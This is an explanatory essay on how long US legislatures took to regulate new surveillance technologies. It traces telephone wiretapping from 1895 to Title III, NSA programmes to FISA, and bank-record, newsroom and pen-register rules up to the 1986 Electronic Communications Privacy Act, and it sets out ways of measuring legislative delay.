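# How fast legislatures have updated surveillance law after new technology

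## What counts as a delay in surveillance law

Surveillance law governs when a state may listen to people's conversations, read their messages, follow their movements or search records about them. Legislatures write most of it and courts write some, and both tend to address methods that police and intelligence agencies already use. Federal agents in the United States were tapping telephones in the 1920s, but the wiretap law that still governs the practice dates from 1968.

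A technology shock is a new capability that lets the state collect or analyse information that existing law did not foresee. Telephone taps and databases of phone locations are examples. A legislature's delay is the time it takes to respond to a shock, but that time can be measured from several dates, and people who pick different ones can call the same legislature quick or negligent. Most of the cases are American, so the American legal terms come first.

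### Warrants and the expectation of privacy

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, in force since 1791, protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. In a criminal investigation, police therefore usually need a warrant, which is a judge's advance permission. Emergencies are the main exception. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court decision on police access to phone-location records, describes the conditions for a warrant. A neutral magistrate must find probable cause, meaning a "fair probability" that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and must set out the scope of the search "with particularity" so that officers cannot rummage.

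None of this applies unless the government has carried out a "search". Until 1967 the Court looked for a physical intrusion. It held that driving a microphone spike through a shared wall into a heating duct was a search, but tapping telephone wires in the street was not. In 1967 it ruled that federal agents had carried out a search when they overheard the calls of a gambler named Charles Katz, using a device fixed to the outside of a public phone booth, although nothing had entered the booth. The test that lawyers took from the case is in Justice Harlan's separate opinion, excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *Katz v. United States (1967)*. The test requires that the person actually expect privacy and that society be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable.

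The reasonable-expectation-of-privacy test complicates the study of delay because technology can change the expectations that judges rely on. Justice Alito (2012) made this point in *United States v. Jones*, a case about a GPS tracker that police had attached to a car, and called the test partly circular. People may trade privacy for convenience or come to see its loss as inevitable. If so, ten years without rules could weaken a constitutional claim as well as postpone it. The Court usually responds by trying to preserve the degree of privacy that people had against the government when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. That standard is firmer in principle, but applying it to a smartphone is not straightforward.

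### Metadata and the third-party doctrine

The content of a communication is its substance, while metadata is information about who communicated with whom, when and from where. American law covers the two in separate statutes. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) explains that the Wiretap Act covers the interception of calls, texts and e-mails as they happen, while another statute covers devices that capture numbers dialled, incoming numbers and the addressing information on e-mail. Metadata has traditionally had weaker protection, on the theory that it reveals less than content does.

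That theory seems to fit location data poorly. Google's Location History, the service at issue in *Chatrie*, logged a phone's position about every two minutes on average. It could place the phone within 20 metres and estimate which floor of a building it was on. An officer with that log can learn who visits a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer without reading any messages.

Companies also hold records like these, which makes the third-party doctrine relevant. Under this doctrine, people lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a company. It comes from *United States v. Miller* (1976), where the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by the bank, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), where it held the same for the numbers a telephone subscriber dials. The Court reasoned that the customer had volunteered the information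 and taken the risk that the company would pass it on.

Since 2018 the U.S. Supreme Court has narrowed the third-party doctrine. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) required police to get a warrant for seven or more days of records showing which cell towers a phone had connected to. In June 2026 the Court held that police conduct a search even when they obtain only two hours of Location History. It reasoned that location is far more revealing than a list of dialled numbers, and that phone users do not "share" it in any ordinary sense.

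How much of the doctrine survives is disputed. Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie*, asked what separates phone location from bank records, which can also show a person's politics, religion and medical appointments. The majority did not overrule *Miller* and confined its holding to location. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), an analysis from the University of North Carolina's School of Government, finds "serious doubt" about the doctrine's future for digital information and says the decision raises as many questions as it answers. One open question is what happens when an agency buys data instead of demanding it. Jim Dempsey, whose reform proposal Brookings summarises, argues that the Fourth Amendment may not cover the purchase at all.

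### What a statute adds to a court ruling

A constitutional ruling sets a minimum that a legislature can exceed. In the 1928 opinion that denied telephone calls constitutional protection, Chief Justice Taft wrote that Congress could still keep intercepted messages out of federal trials. *Privacy* (Stevens and Doyle, 2009), a Congressional Research Service survey of the federal wiretap statutes, lists what Congress had added by then. Illegal wiretapping could bring five years in prison and a fine of $250,000, or $500,000 for an organisation. Victims could sue for damages, lawyers who took part faced professional discipline, and courts could exclude the resulting evidence. The statutes also set out how police must apply for lawful access. A legislature can also require agencies to report how often they use a power, and it can regulate private companies, which the Fourth Amendment does not bind.

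Court rulings are slow in their own right. Brookings counts the years from the police search to the Supreme Court's decision in four technology cases:

| Case | What police did | Search to ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Kyllo* (2001) | Pointed a thermal imager at a house | Well over 9 years |
| *Jones* (2012) | Put a GPS tracker on a car | Over 6 years |
| *Riley* (2014) | Searched an arrested man's phone | Almost 5 years |
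| *Carpenter* (2018) | Obtained cell-tower records | Over 7 years |

*Chatrie* took seven years. Police obtained the geofence warrant in June 2019, and the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026. By then, Google had moved the location data onto users' own devices and could no longer answer such warrants. The Court decided only that a search had taken place and left the warrant's validity to the lower court.

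In *Jones*, Alito argued that legislatures should lead because they can gauge changing public attitudes, draw detailed lines and weigh privacy against safety across a whole subject. He noted that Congress had "promptly" passed a comprehensive wiretap statute after *Katz*. But Congress and most states had passed nothing on GPS tracking, so he decided the case under the Fourth Amendment. The *Chatrie* majority treated the matter as a judicial duty that does not wait for Congress. Whichever view is right, a ruling like *Katz* can push a legislature to act, so it counts as a cause of the statute and not as the end of the delay.

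A legislature can also set itself a deadline with a sunset clause, which ends a legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. When Stevens and Doyle published their survey on 3 December 2009, two powers under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act were due to lapse on 31 December. One was for wiretaps that follow a target from phone to phone, and the other was for business records. The expiry date puts such a law on the agenda even without a scandal or court case.

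### Five dates and two lags

A full record of a case includes five dates. In a hypothetical case, a country's police fit street lamps with microphones that can pick up conversations on the pavement.

| Date | What it marks | The street-lamp case |
|---|---|---|
| First use | The state's first known use of the capability | March 2010: police switch the microphones on |
| Public disclosure | The public learns of it | March 2016: a newspaper reports it |
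| Trigger | An event puts a law on the agenda | June 2018: a court throws out a conviction |
| Enactment | The statute becomes law | December 2019 |
| Entry into force | The statute starts to bind | July 2021 |

Total lag runs from first known use to the statute, here nine years and nine months. Trigger lag runs from the trigger to enactment, here eighteen months. Counting from the newspaper story to enactment gives three years and nine months, and counting from first use until the rules became binding gives eleven years and four months. A minister defending the government would quote the eighteen months and a critic would quote the eleven years, though both figures are accurate.

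Total lag is the time people lived under a power that no specific statute governed. Trigger lag is closer to a measure of how fast the legislature works once something has forced it to act. The disclosure date helps to distinguish delay caused by secrecy from delay caused by neglect, since most legislators can hardly be blamed for failing to regulate microphones they didn't know about.

Each measure has a bias. The first use of a technology is often secret, and archives and leaks tend to reveal earlier dates, so the measured total lag is more likely to grow over time than to shrink. Trigger lags will nearly always look short if researchers pick the scandal just before a statute as the trigger and overlook earlier scandals that produced no legislation.

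A simpler scheme, devised in 2026 for AI rules, uses three dates: the announcement of a capability (T0), a government's first formal recognition of it (T1) and the first binding rule (T2). Recognition lag is T1 − T0, response lag is T2 − T1, and total lag is their sum. The scheme separates noticing a capability from acting on it more precisely than the five dates do. Recognition lag can be negative if a government moves early. Europe's is negative for ChatGPT because the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out.

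The AI scheme applies only partly to surveillance. Its T0 is a public date, because AI companies announce their models. Agencies do not announce wiretaps, so the nearest equivalent for a secret programme may be unknown for decades. The scheme also does not include a trigger. Its results so far, months for some Chinese rules and years for the EU's, are therefore not directly comparable with a total lag that starts at first use by the state.

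### Cases with no statute yet

Some shocks never get a statute, or have not got one yet. A geofence warrant, the kind at issue in *Chatrie*, requires a company to identify phones that were near a crime scene at a given time. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In April 2026 Brookings was still describing proposals for a federal law on them. By then the lag was about ten years and still growing. Statisticians call such a case right-censored, because only a minimum length is known.

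Leaving out capabilities that still have no statute makes legislatures look faster than they are, because these cases often have the longest delays. For example, if three capabilities got statutes after 4, 6 and 8 years, and two others still have none after 15 and 20 years, the average delay for the first three is 6 years. Including the other two, with their delays so far, raises the average to at least 53 ÷ 5, or 10.6 years.

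The median copes better. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, tracks the share of cases still unanswered after t years:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

The product runs over every lag up to t at which a statute arrived; dᵢ is the number of statutes that arrived at that lag and nᵢ is the number of cases still waiting just before it. In the example, the share still waiting falls to 4/5 after four years, 3/5 after six and 2/5 after eight. It first drops below half at eight years, so the median is eight years, whereas the finished cases alone would give six. A newer case that has waited only five years would count at the four-year step and then leave the calculation, so no one has to guess how it will end. The method assumes that cases still waiting will behave like the others, which is doubtful if newer technologies are harder to legislate for. It also leaves out capabilities that are still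 secret.

A capability can disappear before any legislature deals with it, as Google's store of location data did in July 2025. Whether that closes the case depends on how broadly one defines the shock. NC Criminal Law points out that many other apps, including the Starbucks app, still collect location, so a case defined as "location records held by app companies" remains open even if one defined as "Google Location History" does not. A single statute can also cover several capabilities of different ages. The newest capability then has the shortest lag, which can make the legislature appear to be speeding up when it has acted only once.

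### Restricting and authorising

An update to surveillance law may restrict a practice, authorise it, or do both. The American wiretap statutes, for example, make it a crime to intercept calls without court approval, unless a party to the call consents, and give police a procedure for getting that approval. The lag is measured the same way whatever the update does. If the legislature in the street-lamp example had voted in December 2019 to let police record any pavement conversation without a warrant, the total lag would still be nine years and nine months, and the trigger lag would still be eighteen months.

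The speed at which a law passes therefore doesn't show whether it is good or was carefully considered. A law passed within weeks of an attack may grant powers that few members have had time to read about. A law that takes three years may have spent that time in hearings, or it may have sat in committee without anyone looking at it. Any lag should be reported alongside what the statute allowed and what it forbade.

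## Telegraph and telephone tapping, 1862 to 1968

### State laws and the first police taps

Telegraph operators in the 1850s could read the messages they handled. The sender gave a written message to one operator, and another wrote it out at the far end. In 1850 New York made it a misdemeanour for an operator to use or reveal a message without the consent of the sender or the recipient, and Pennsylvania passed a similar law in 1851, as Jepsen recounts in *Reversing The Whispering Gallery of Dionysius* (2014).

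California made it a crime in 1862 for outsiders to intercept telegraph messages. The provision was section 6 of an act regulating the telegraph, according to Legislative Intent Service's *Penal Code Section 631* (2025). Smithsonian Magazine's *A Brief History of Surveillance in America* calls it the earliest statute against wiretapping and dates it to just after the Pacific Telegraph Company reached the West Coast. The first person convicted of the crime, in 1864, was D.C. Williams, a stockbroker who listened in on companies' telegraph lines and sold what he heard to traders.

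California legislated almost as soon as the long-distance line arrived, but the law's first target was a thief of business news. No such law applied to the federal government, which was already reading telegrams. On 20 April 1861, at the start of the Civil War, it took control of the lines out of Washington and installed a military censor. A month later, US marshals entered telegraph offices in the major cities and seized copies of every telegram from the previous year, including more than 255,000 in Chicago alone. Jepsen finds that the seized telegrams yielded little useful intelligence and that people whose messages the government took had no legal recourse.

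The telephone brought a second round of state laws. Illinois outlawed telephone tapping in 1895, and California extended its telegraph ban to telephones in 1905. Police in New York City began secretly tapping suspects' calls in 1895, with the telephone company's full cooperation, according to Jepsen (2023). Accounts differ on whether this was legal. Jepsen writes that no law then covered wiretap evidence, and that an 1895 state law could be read as allowing police to tap in criminal investigations. In 1967, the U.S. Supreme Court described an 1895 New York act as a prohibition that the police had ignored.

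The public learned of the practice in 1916. The city was investigating Catholic orphanages, and police tapped the telephone of William Farrell, a priest who had written anonymous pamphlets against the investigation. Farrell suspected the tap, so he and a superior discussed made-up plots over the telephone, and investigators then questioned them about the details. A grand jury came within one vote of indicting the mayor, who lost the next election. History News Network's *How the Public Stopped Worrying and Learned to Love Wiretapping* calls the affair the first national wiretapping scandal and reports that police were tapping hundreds of telephones a year.

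Congress passed its first wiretap law two years later, as a temporary wartime measure to protect government secrets. By 1928, Stevens and Doyle report, at least 41 of the 48 states had banned wiretapping, forbidden telephone and telegraph staff to reveal messages, or both. No federal statute protected telephone calls.

### *Olmstead* and the trespass rule

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Olmstead v. United States* (1928) concerned a liquor business in Seattle during Prohibition. The business employed at least 50 people, used two seagoing vessels and probably had sales of more than $2 million a year. Federal prohibition officers tapped its telephones for nearly five months and produced 775 typewritten pages of notes. They attached their wires in the basement of an office building and in the streets near the suspects' houses, without entering any defendant's home or office. Wiretapping was a misdemeanour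 under a 1909 Washington State law, so the officers apparently committed a crime to gather their evidence.

Five justices upheld the convictions. Chief Justice Taft read the Fourth Amendment as protecting only material things, and the officers had only listened, without taking anything or entering the defendants' premises. He reasoned that sealed letters were different because the government ran the post and forbade anyone else to open the mail, but gave telephone calls no such protection. He also argued that a person who installs a telephone intends to send his voice outside, and that the wires are no more part of his house than the highways they run along. Wiretapping was a misdemeanour under state law, but this did not help Olmstead because common law admitted evidence however the police had obtained it. Taft left any change to that rule to Congress.

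Justice Brandeis, dissenting, interpreted the Fourth Amendment by its purpose. The Court had already applied it in cases without a search in the ordinary sense, such as when a friendly visitor took a suspect's papers. Brandeis saw no essential difference between a sealed letter and a private call, but he thought tapping did more harm than opening a letter because it exposes the people at both ends, on every subject, and everyone else who calls the number. He also expected the technology to improve, and wrote that the government might one day reproduce papers in court without removing them from a drawer. On his reasoning, a Constitution that covered only the methods known in 1791 would protect people less with each new invention.

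Brandeis also argued that, whether or not the Fourth Amendment applied, a court should not convict people on evidence that officers had obtained by crime. Justice Holmes agreed with this argument and called the practice "dirty business", but he did not say that the amendment applied.

### Section 605 and a reading of the word "and"

Congress legislated six years later, in section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934. The section provides that no person "shall intercept any communication and divulge or publish" its contents without the sender's authority. Congress had extended a 1927 rule about radio messages to cover wires. It is doubtful whether Congress meant to stop police tapping. The chairman of a New York legislative committee later called the section a "brief, obscure, and undebated clause", but the U.S. Supreme Court noted that "some say" Congress was answering *Olmstead*.

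Two rulings in Nardone v. United States made the clause effective. In 1937 the Court held that "no person" included federal officers, so they could not repeat intercepted calls in court. In 1939 it also barred evidence that agents had found by following up an illegal tap. Without the second ruling, agents could have listened to a smuggler name his warehouse, raided it, and presented the goods at trial without mentioning the tap.

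The Justice Department kept tapping. Attorney General Robert Jackson told a House committee in 1941 that no federal statute prohibited interception by itself. On his reading, an offence required both intercepting and divulging. The department reasoned that an agent who reported a call to a superior had not divulged it, because the superior was in effect doing the tapping through him. Under this interpretation, agents could tap for leads as long as nobody took the results to court.

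Senator Thomas Hennings of Missouri, who chaired the Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights, set out the case against this reading in *The Wiretapping-Eavesdropping Problem* (1960). He cited the defence lawyer Edward Bennett Williams, who pointed out that section 605 also forbids a person to *use* an intercepted message for his own or another's benefit. Agencies tap to use what they hear, so Williams thought the FBI was plainly breaking the law. His seems the better reading of the text, but it had little practical effect because the department that tapped also decided whom to prosecute. No federal officer had faced charges by 1959.

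FBI director J. Edgar Hoover reported only 74 telephone taps in operation in February 1959, all for internal security or cases where a life was at risk. Hoover had opposed a wiretapping statute in 1939, arguing that the abuses would far outweigh the value to law enforcement, but by 1941 he supported taps in cases of espionage, sabotage, kidnapping and extortion.

### Why Congress could not agree

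By the 1950s, almost nobody was satisfied with the law. In *The Wiretapping Entanglement*, Brown and Peer (1959) imagined a federal agent who overhears a racketeer arranging a heroin shipment on a wiretap. The agent can seize the drugs and arrest the underlings, but the racketeer goes free if the tap is the only evidence against him. Opponents of tapping, on the other hand, complained that section 605 appeared to ban the practice but did not stop it.

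New York amended its constitution in 1938 to let police wiretap with a judge's order. In *Benanti v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that evidence from such a tap could not support a federal conviction and that Congress had not meant to allow contradictory state laws. A New York detective who followed state procedure and then testified about the call was committing a federal crime, although a 1952 ruling still allowed state courts to admit his testimony.

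Several bills to fix this failed in Congress. In 1938 the Senate passed a bill to legalise federal tapping, and the journalist Meyer Berger (1938), in *A History of Wire-Tapping*, described it as awaiting action in the House. Representative Emanuel Celler's H.R. 104, introduced in 1957, would have let federal officers tap with a court order and use the results at trial. It reached the full House Judiciary Committee with a favourable report in May 1958 but lapsed when Congress adjourned. Senator John McClellan's S. 3013, of January 1958, would have restored the states' power to authorise taps, but the Senate commerce committee did not act on it. In 1962 Manhattan's district attorney was still asking senators to make wiretap evidence admissible.

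The people who wanted a new law disagreed about what it should say. The Justice Department wanted to use wiretap evidence in court but insisted that the attorney general approve the taps, while most of the bills left approval to judges. State prosecutors wanted no federal interference, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed wiretapping for any purpose. Hennings asked prosecutors for case-by-case proof that they needed taps and judged the need "not proven".

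A warrant requirement also didn't look like much of a compromise to anyone who had seen New York's. William Rogers, attorney general when Hennings wrote, had worked as a prosecutor there and recalled that getting a judge's permission was "pretty easy". Officials counted 480 wiretap orders in New York City for 1952. Samuel Dash, a former Philadelphia prosecutor who directed a national study published in 1959 as *The Eavesdroppers*, estimated that the city's police ran at least 18,000 taps a year. His figure is rough because he relied on anonymous informants and on watching officers check out equipment, but even a tenth of it would be nearly four times the 1952 number of orders.

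Brown and Peer blamed Congress for failing to modernise the law. Hennings denied that neglect was the problem and wrote that Congress had found "no more attractive solution on which a majority could agree". The repeated hearings support his account. Another factor was that the deadlock did little to hinder the police. Officers in Chicago told Dash's team that they would tap whether or not it was legal, and that a bill would only draw attention to them.

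Hidden microphones made the problem larger, because Section 605 covered messages sent by wire or radio, not conversations in a room. In 1942 the Supreme Court had approved the use of a listening device placed against an office wall, because nobody had trespassed. *Benanti* then made evidence from telephone taps risky to use but did not restrict microphones, just as the transistor was making them smaller. Post45, a journal of American literature and culture, attributes the rapid growth of the bugging business to that gap. In July 1958 an investigator for a House subcommittee tried to bug the hotel room of Bernard Goldfine, a businessman under inquiry, and newspaper readers learned that no federal law forbade it.

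Hennings considered bugs worse than wiretaps because they could reach every room of a home. Dash testified that police and private users relied more on microphones and similar devices than on wiretaps. A bill covering only telephone lines would therefore have missed much of the eavesdropping, but a broader bill had to regulate devices that police could use freely in most of the country. As late as 1967, only seven states restricted bugs, while 36 prohibited wiretapping.

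### *Berger* and *Katz*

The U.S. Supreme Court broke the deadlock on 12 June 1967, when it struck down a New York eavesdropping law in *Berger v. New York*. The case arose from bribes for liquor licences. Under that law, a judge had let investigators hide a recorder in a lawyer's office for 60 days, and what they heard led to a second bug and to Berger, the go-between.

The U.S. Supreme Court's objections were effectively instructions for drafting a new law. The New York law did not require police to suspect a particular crime or to describe the conversations they wanted. It allowed two months of continuous listening on a single showing of cause, and a judge could extend that merely "in the public interest". Police did not have to stop listening once they had what they wanted, notify the target, show special facts that would excuse the secrecy, or report back to the judge. The Court contrasted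 this with a case from the year before, in which two judges had approved a recorder for a specific meeting based on a detailed sworn statement.

*Katz v. United States*, decided on 18 December, suggested that an eavesdropping law could pass such a test, though some readers had thought none could. The Court abandoned the trespass rule, and in a later case it called *Katz* "a clear break with the past". But it also indicated in *Katz* that a judge could have approved surveillance as short and narrow as the agents' listening at Katz's phone booth. Justice Black, dissenting, disagreed that eavesdropping was a search, but he acknowledged that the majority had shown states how to write a valid law where *Berger* had set up "what appeared to be insuperable obstacles".

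Before *Katz*, inaction by Congress suited agencies that tapped quietly for leads. *Katz* made warrantless taps and bugs unconstitutional in ordinary criminal investigations, so police needed a reliable procedure for getting permission. Both sides now had a reason to accept a statute based on warrants.

Political concern about crime also increased support for a wiretap law. The law professor Herman Schwartz (1965) observed growing pressure to authorise eavesdropping, partly because of "a serious and apparently growing crime problem". In 1967 a presidential commission on crime emphasised the need for wiretaps against organised crime. Assassins killed Martin Luther King in April 1968 and Robert Kennedy in June. On 19 June the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act became law, with the wiretap rules as its Title III.

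### How Title III works

Title III generally bans wiretapping and bugging, and police can get an exception only when investigating a crime on its list. *Communications Privacy in the Digital Age* (1997), a law-journal article on the wiretap laws, counts 26 listed offences in 1968, mostly espionage, treason, violent crime and offences typical of organised crime. A senior prosecutor must approve the application. A judge must then find probable cause to believe that the suspect is committing a listed crime and that the tap will pick up conversations about it.

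To show that a tap is necessary, police must also explain in the application why ordinary methods, such as informants or physical surveillance, have failed, or why they would probably fail or be too dangerous. This requirement addresses the complaint in *Berger* about secrecy, which a tap needs because a target who knew of it would stop talking.

An order lasts no more than 30 days, and the listening must end earlier if police get what they were after. An extension requires a new application and a new finding of probable cause. Officers must also "minimise", or avoid intercepting conversations unrelated to the crime. If a suspect's daughter rings her doctor on a tapped family telephone, they should stop listening. Minimisation helps limit the search, as a precise description does in an ordinary warrant, because a telephone line carries every conversation and lacks the physical limits of a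 house.

When the tap ends, police give the recordings to the judge, who seals them, and the people named in the order normally receive notice within 90 days. A defendant can challenge the grounds for the tap and the way officers carried it out. If the challenge succeeds, the court suppresses the recordings and any evidence derived from them.

In 1955 the Justice Department refused to give a House committee even an inventory of the FBI's wiretapping equipment. Since 1968, judges and prosecutors have had to report each wiretap order to the administrative office of the federal courts, which publishes yearly totals of authorised taps for Congress.

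The safeguards appear to have loosened. By 1996 the list had grown to 95 offences, and judges that year approved 1,149 applications and denied one. In one case an appeals court accepted a minimisation routine in which agents listened to two of every three minutes. They intercepted 8,126 minutes of a defendant's calls, of which 223 were relevant to the charges. The low refusal rate might mean that prosecutors prepare careful applications, but the minimisation case is harder to excuse. *Communications Privacy in the Digital Age* blames both Congress and the courts for the weaker safeguards.

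Title III left national-security taps aside, and it covered only voice communications until Congress extended it to e-mail and other electronic messages in 1986.

### Seventy-three years and six months

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| First use, 1895 | New York City police begin tapping telephones |
| Public disclosure, 1916 | The scandal over the taps on Catholic clergy |
| Trigger, 18 December 1967 | *Katz* |
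| Enactment, 19 June 1968 | Title III |

The total lag is about 73 years, and the trigger lag is six months. Secrecy can explain at most the first 21 years of the total lag, because the other 52 came after the New York scandal.

Counting to section 605 instead of Title III would cut the total lag to 39 years, but Title III is the better endpoint for a statute governing wiretapping, because section 605 gave police no procedure to follow and did not stop federal agents from tapping. The choice of trigger matters more. Congress took just over a year to act after *Berger*, but 40 years after *Olmstead*, in which Taft had invited it to legislate. When the six-month period began, Congress had been holding hearings on the subject for decades and the Court had just outlined the constitutional requirements.

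The total lag was shorter for hidden microphones. Federal agents were using them by 1942, when the Court ruled on the office-wall device, so the lag was at least 26 years.

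## Intelligence scandals, bank records and e-mail, 1972 to 1988

Title III gave police a procedure for tapping criminal suspects, but it did not settle whether a president could order national security taps without a judge's approval. Presidents had been doing so since 1940. Congress wrote rules for these taps in 1978, after a Supreme Court ruling, a newspaper investigation and a long Senate inquiry. Over the next decade it also passed laws on bank records, newsroom searches, e-mail and video rentals. The fastest of these laws came thirteen months after the event that prompted it, and the slowest took more than seven years. The speed seems to have depended largely on who was asking for the law.

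### The *Keith* ruling

On 19 June 1972, four years to the day after Title III became law, the Supreme Court decided *United States v. United States District Court*, known as the *Keith* case after the trial judge, Damon Keith. Prosecutors had charged Lawrence Plamondon with bombing an office of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Agents had overheard him on a wiretap that the attorney general had approved without a judge's approval. The government relied on a clause in Title III under which nothing in the act limited the president's constitutional power to protect the country.

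All the justices who heard the case rejected that argument. The Court held that the clause left the president's powers unchanged and that the Fourth Amendment required a warrant for tapping domestic groups. It expressed no view on taps aimed at foreign powers or their agents. Justice Powell's opinion invited Congress to write separate, possibly looser, rules for domestic security cases, and suggested that the government could take sensitive applications to a specially designated court. Congress created such a court six years later, though for foreign intelligence cases.

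### What the Church Committee found

In 1973 the Justice Department asked intelligence agencies whether they had overheard the defendant in a criminal case, and learned that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had been searching them for Americans whose names were on its lists. Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the agency in October that the lists were of "questionable legality". The NSA dropped them that year, while the public still knew nothing about them.

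On 22 December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on the antiwar movement inside the United States. The Senate set up an investigating committee the following month under Frank Church of Idaho. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* describes three NSA programmes, none of which used warrants.

The largest, SHAMROCK, began in August 1945, when Army officers asked the international telegraph companies for foreign governments' messages. The companies' lawyers advised that this would be illegal in peacetime, but the companies agreed on condition that the attorney general protect them from lawsuits and that the government immediately try to make the operation legal. No law legalizing it followed, and the copying went on until May 1975. In the later years, NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. Nobody told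 the companies that the agency was also reading Americans' messages, and they apparently never asked.

For the watch lists, other agencies gave the NSA names, and its analysts looked for them in the international traffic it was already collecting. Between 1967 and 1973 about 1,200 American names appeared on the list for civil disturbances, roughly 950 of them from the FBI. The aim was to find out whether foreigners were directing the civil rights and antiwar movements. The NSA sent out about 2,000 reports between 1969 and 1973, and the Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support or control.

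In the third programme, narcotics agents got around the rules for ordinary wiretaps. They wanted to hear calls to South America from public telephone booths in New York. They concluded that they could not legally tap the booths, so they asked the NSA to monitor the international links instead. A tap would have picked up calls from only a few booths, but the links carried calls from cities all over the country because the telephone network routed them through New York.

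The NSA's general counsel told the committee that no statute controlled or limited the agency's interception of communications. President Truman had created the agency in 1952 with a top-secret directive, and further secret directives defined its work.

### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act

The Ford administration backed a bill in March 1976, but the full Senate never voted on it. A new version passed the Senate 95 to 1 in April 1978, and President Carter signed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) on 25 October.

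FISA requires the government to get an order from a special court before carrying out "electronic surveillance" for foreign intelligence. The chief justice picks the court's members from sitting federal judges. Goitein (2026) explains in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, a statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, that the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. For an American citizen or permanent resident, being an "agent" must involve possible crime, such as espionage, sabotage or terrorism. Foreigners get less protection because the definition of an agent is much broader for them.

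Suppose the FBI suspects that an American engineer is passing designs to a foreign embassy. Under Title III, agents would need probable cause of a listed crime, and the engineer would normally be notified after the tap ended. Under FISA, agents would need to show only that he was probably working secretly for a foreign power in ways that "involve or may involve" a crime. He would learn of the tap only if the government used the results in a prosecution. *Communications Privacy in the Digital Age* reports that the FISA court refused no applications in its first seventeen years. That record is hard to interpret because the court sat in secret and heard only the government's side.

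The act left out most surveillance abroad. As Goitein explains, the government needs no order from the court to collect a foreign target's communications overseas, even if an American is at the other end. The act's definition of electronic surveillance, which Congress based on the communications network of 1978, also depended on how a message travelled. The NSA needed an order to intercept a foreign official's call to Chicago by tapping a cable on American soil, but not to pick the same call out of a satellite signal while targeting the official.

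The total lag was 33 years from the start of SHAMROCK. Secrecy accounts for about 30 of them, because Church did not make the programme's history public until November 1975. With police wiretaps, by contrast, most of the delay came after the public knew. The trigger lag is three years and ten months from the newspaper report, or six years and four months from *Keith*. The newspaper report is the better starting point because *Keith* concerned domestic groups and had not led to a statute by the time the scandal broke, although Powell's opinion influenced the design of the law.

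### Three rulings that Congress answered

In the same period the Supreme Court upheld three police practices that Congress later restricted.

| Ruling | What the Court allowed | Statute | Trigger lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Miller*, 21 April 1976 | Obtaining bank records without a warrant | Right to Financial Privacy Act, 10 November 1978 | 2 years 7 months |
| *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily*, 31 May 1978 | Searching a newspaper that was not under suspicion | Privacy Protection Act, 13 October 1980 | 2 years 4 months |
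| *Smith v. Maryland*, 20 June 1979 | Recording dialled numbers without a warrant | Electronic Communications Privacy Act, 21 October 1986 | 7 years 4 months |

In *Miller*, federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery had obtained a man's cheques and statements from two banks, and the banks did not tell him. The Right to Financial Privacy Act generally requires a federal agency to notify the customer, who has a short time to ask a court to block the request. The agency can still get the records by showing that they are relevant to a legitimate inquiry. The act has no general warrant requirement and does not bind state police.

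*Zurcher* arose from a 1971 search of a student newspaper at Stanford University, where police with a warrant looked for photographs of demonstrators who had attacked officers. The Court held that police could search the premises of people they did not suspect of anything, and added that legislatures were free to give more protection. The Privacy Protection Act generally requires police to use a subpoena to get material from journalists and others preparing work for the public, unless they suspect the holder of the crime or need the material to prevent death or serious injury. An editor can challenge a subpoena in court before handing anything over. The case shows only how quickly Congress could respond to a ruling, because the search did not involve a new technology.

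In *Smith*, Baltimore police suspected a man of robbing a woman and then making threatening calls to her. They had the telephone company install a pen register, a device that records the numbers a subscriber dials. The Court ruled that they needed no warrant, and no general federal statute governed the practice for the next seven years.

The 1986 rules required little of investigators who wanted a pen register order. Under the text printed in the Congressional Record (1986), a government lawyer certifies that the numbers are likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation, and the judge "shall" then issue an order for up to 60 days. The judge does not assess the evidence for the claim. According to *Communications Privacy in the Digital Age*, nobody in 1997 knew of a judge who had ever refused an order. In 1995 the Justice Department's agencies alone used 3,414 pen register orders, covering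 the telephones of 7,899 people.

Congress took three times as long to legislate on dialled numbers as on bank records and newsrooms. The police did not need a statute after *Smith*, but that cannot fully explain the delay, because they did not need one after *Miller* either. Timing may have helped the bank customers. Their law passed as part of a larger banking bill 16 days after FISA, in a Congress that had spent years hearing about government spying. Newspapers had an obvious interest in reversing *Zurcher* and could put their case to the public every day.

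Telephone subscribers had no comparable lobby, and a list of dialled numbers probably seemed less private than a bank statement or a reporter's notes. Congress passed the pen register rules only when it attached them to a bill that several industries wanted for other reasons. The lack of an organised lobby seems the most likely explanation for the delay, though three cases are too few to prove it.

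### The coalition behind the 1986 act

Title III of the 1968 law protected against the "aural acquisition" of a communication, which meant listening to it. Tapping a line to overhear a conversation was therefore a federal crime, but the statute did not cover tapping the line to copy an e-mail. It also applied only to common carriers, the telephone companies that served the general public, and not to the private networks that many large companies had built.

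The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986) traces the new law to a January 1984 letter in which Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont asked the attorney general whether federal wiretap law covered e-mail. The Justice Department replied in March that coverage depended on whether the people communicating had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and that this was "not always clear or obvious". Its reply also suggested that agents needed no warrant to capture the microwave portion of an ordinary long-distance call if they did not listen to it. The department withdrew that suggestion in a second letter.

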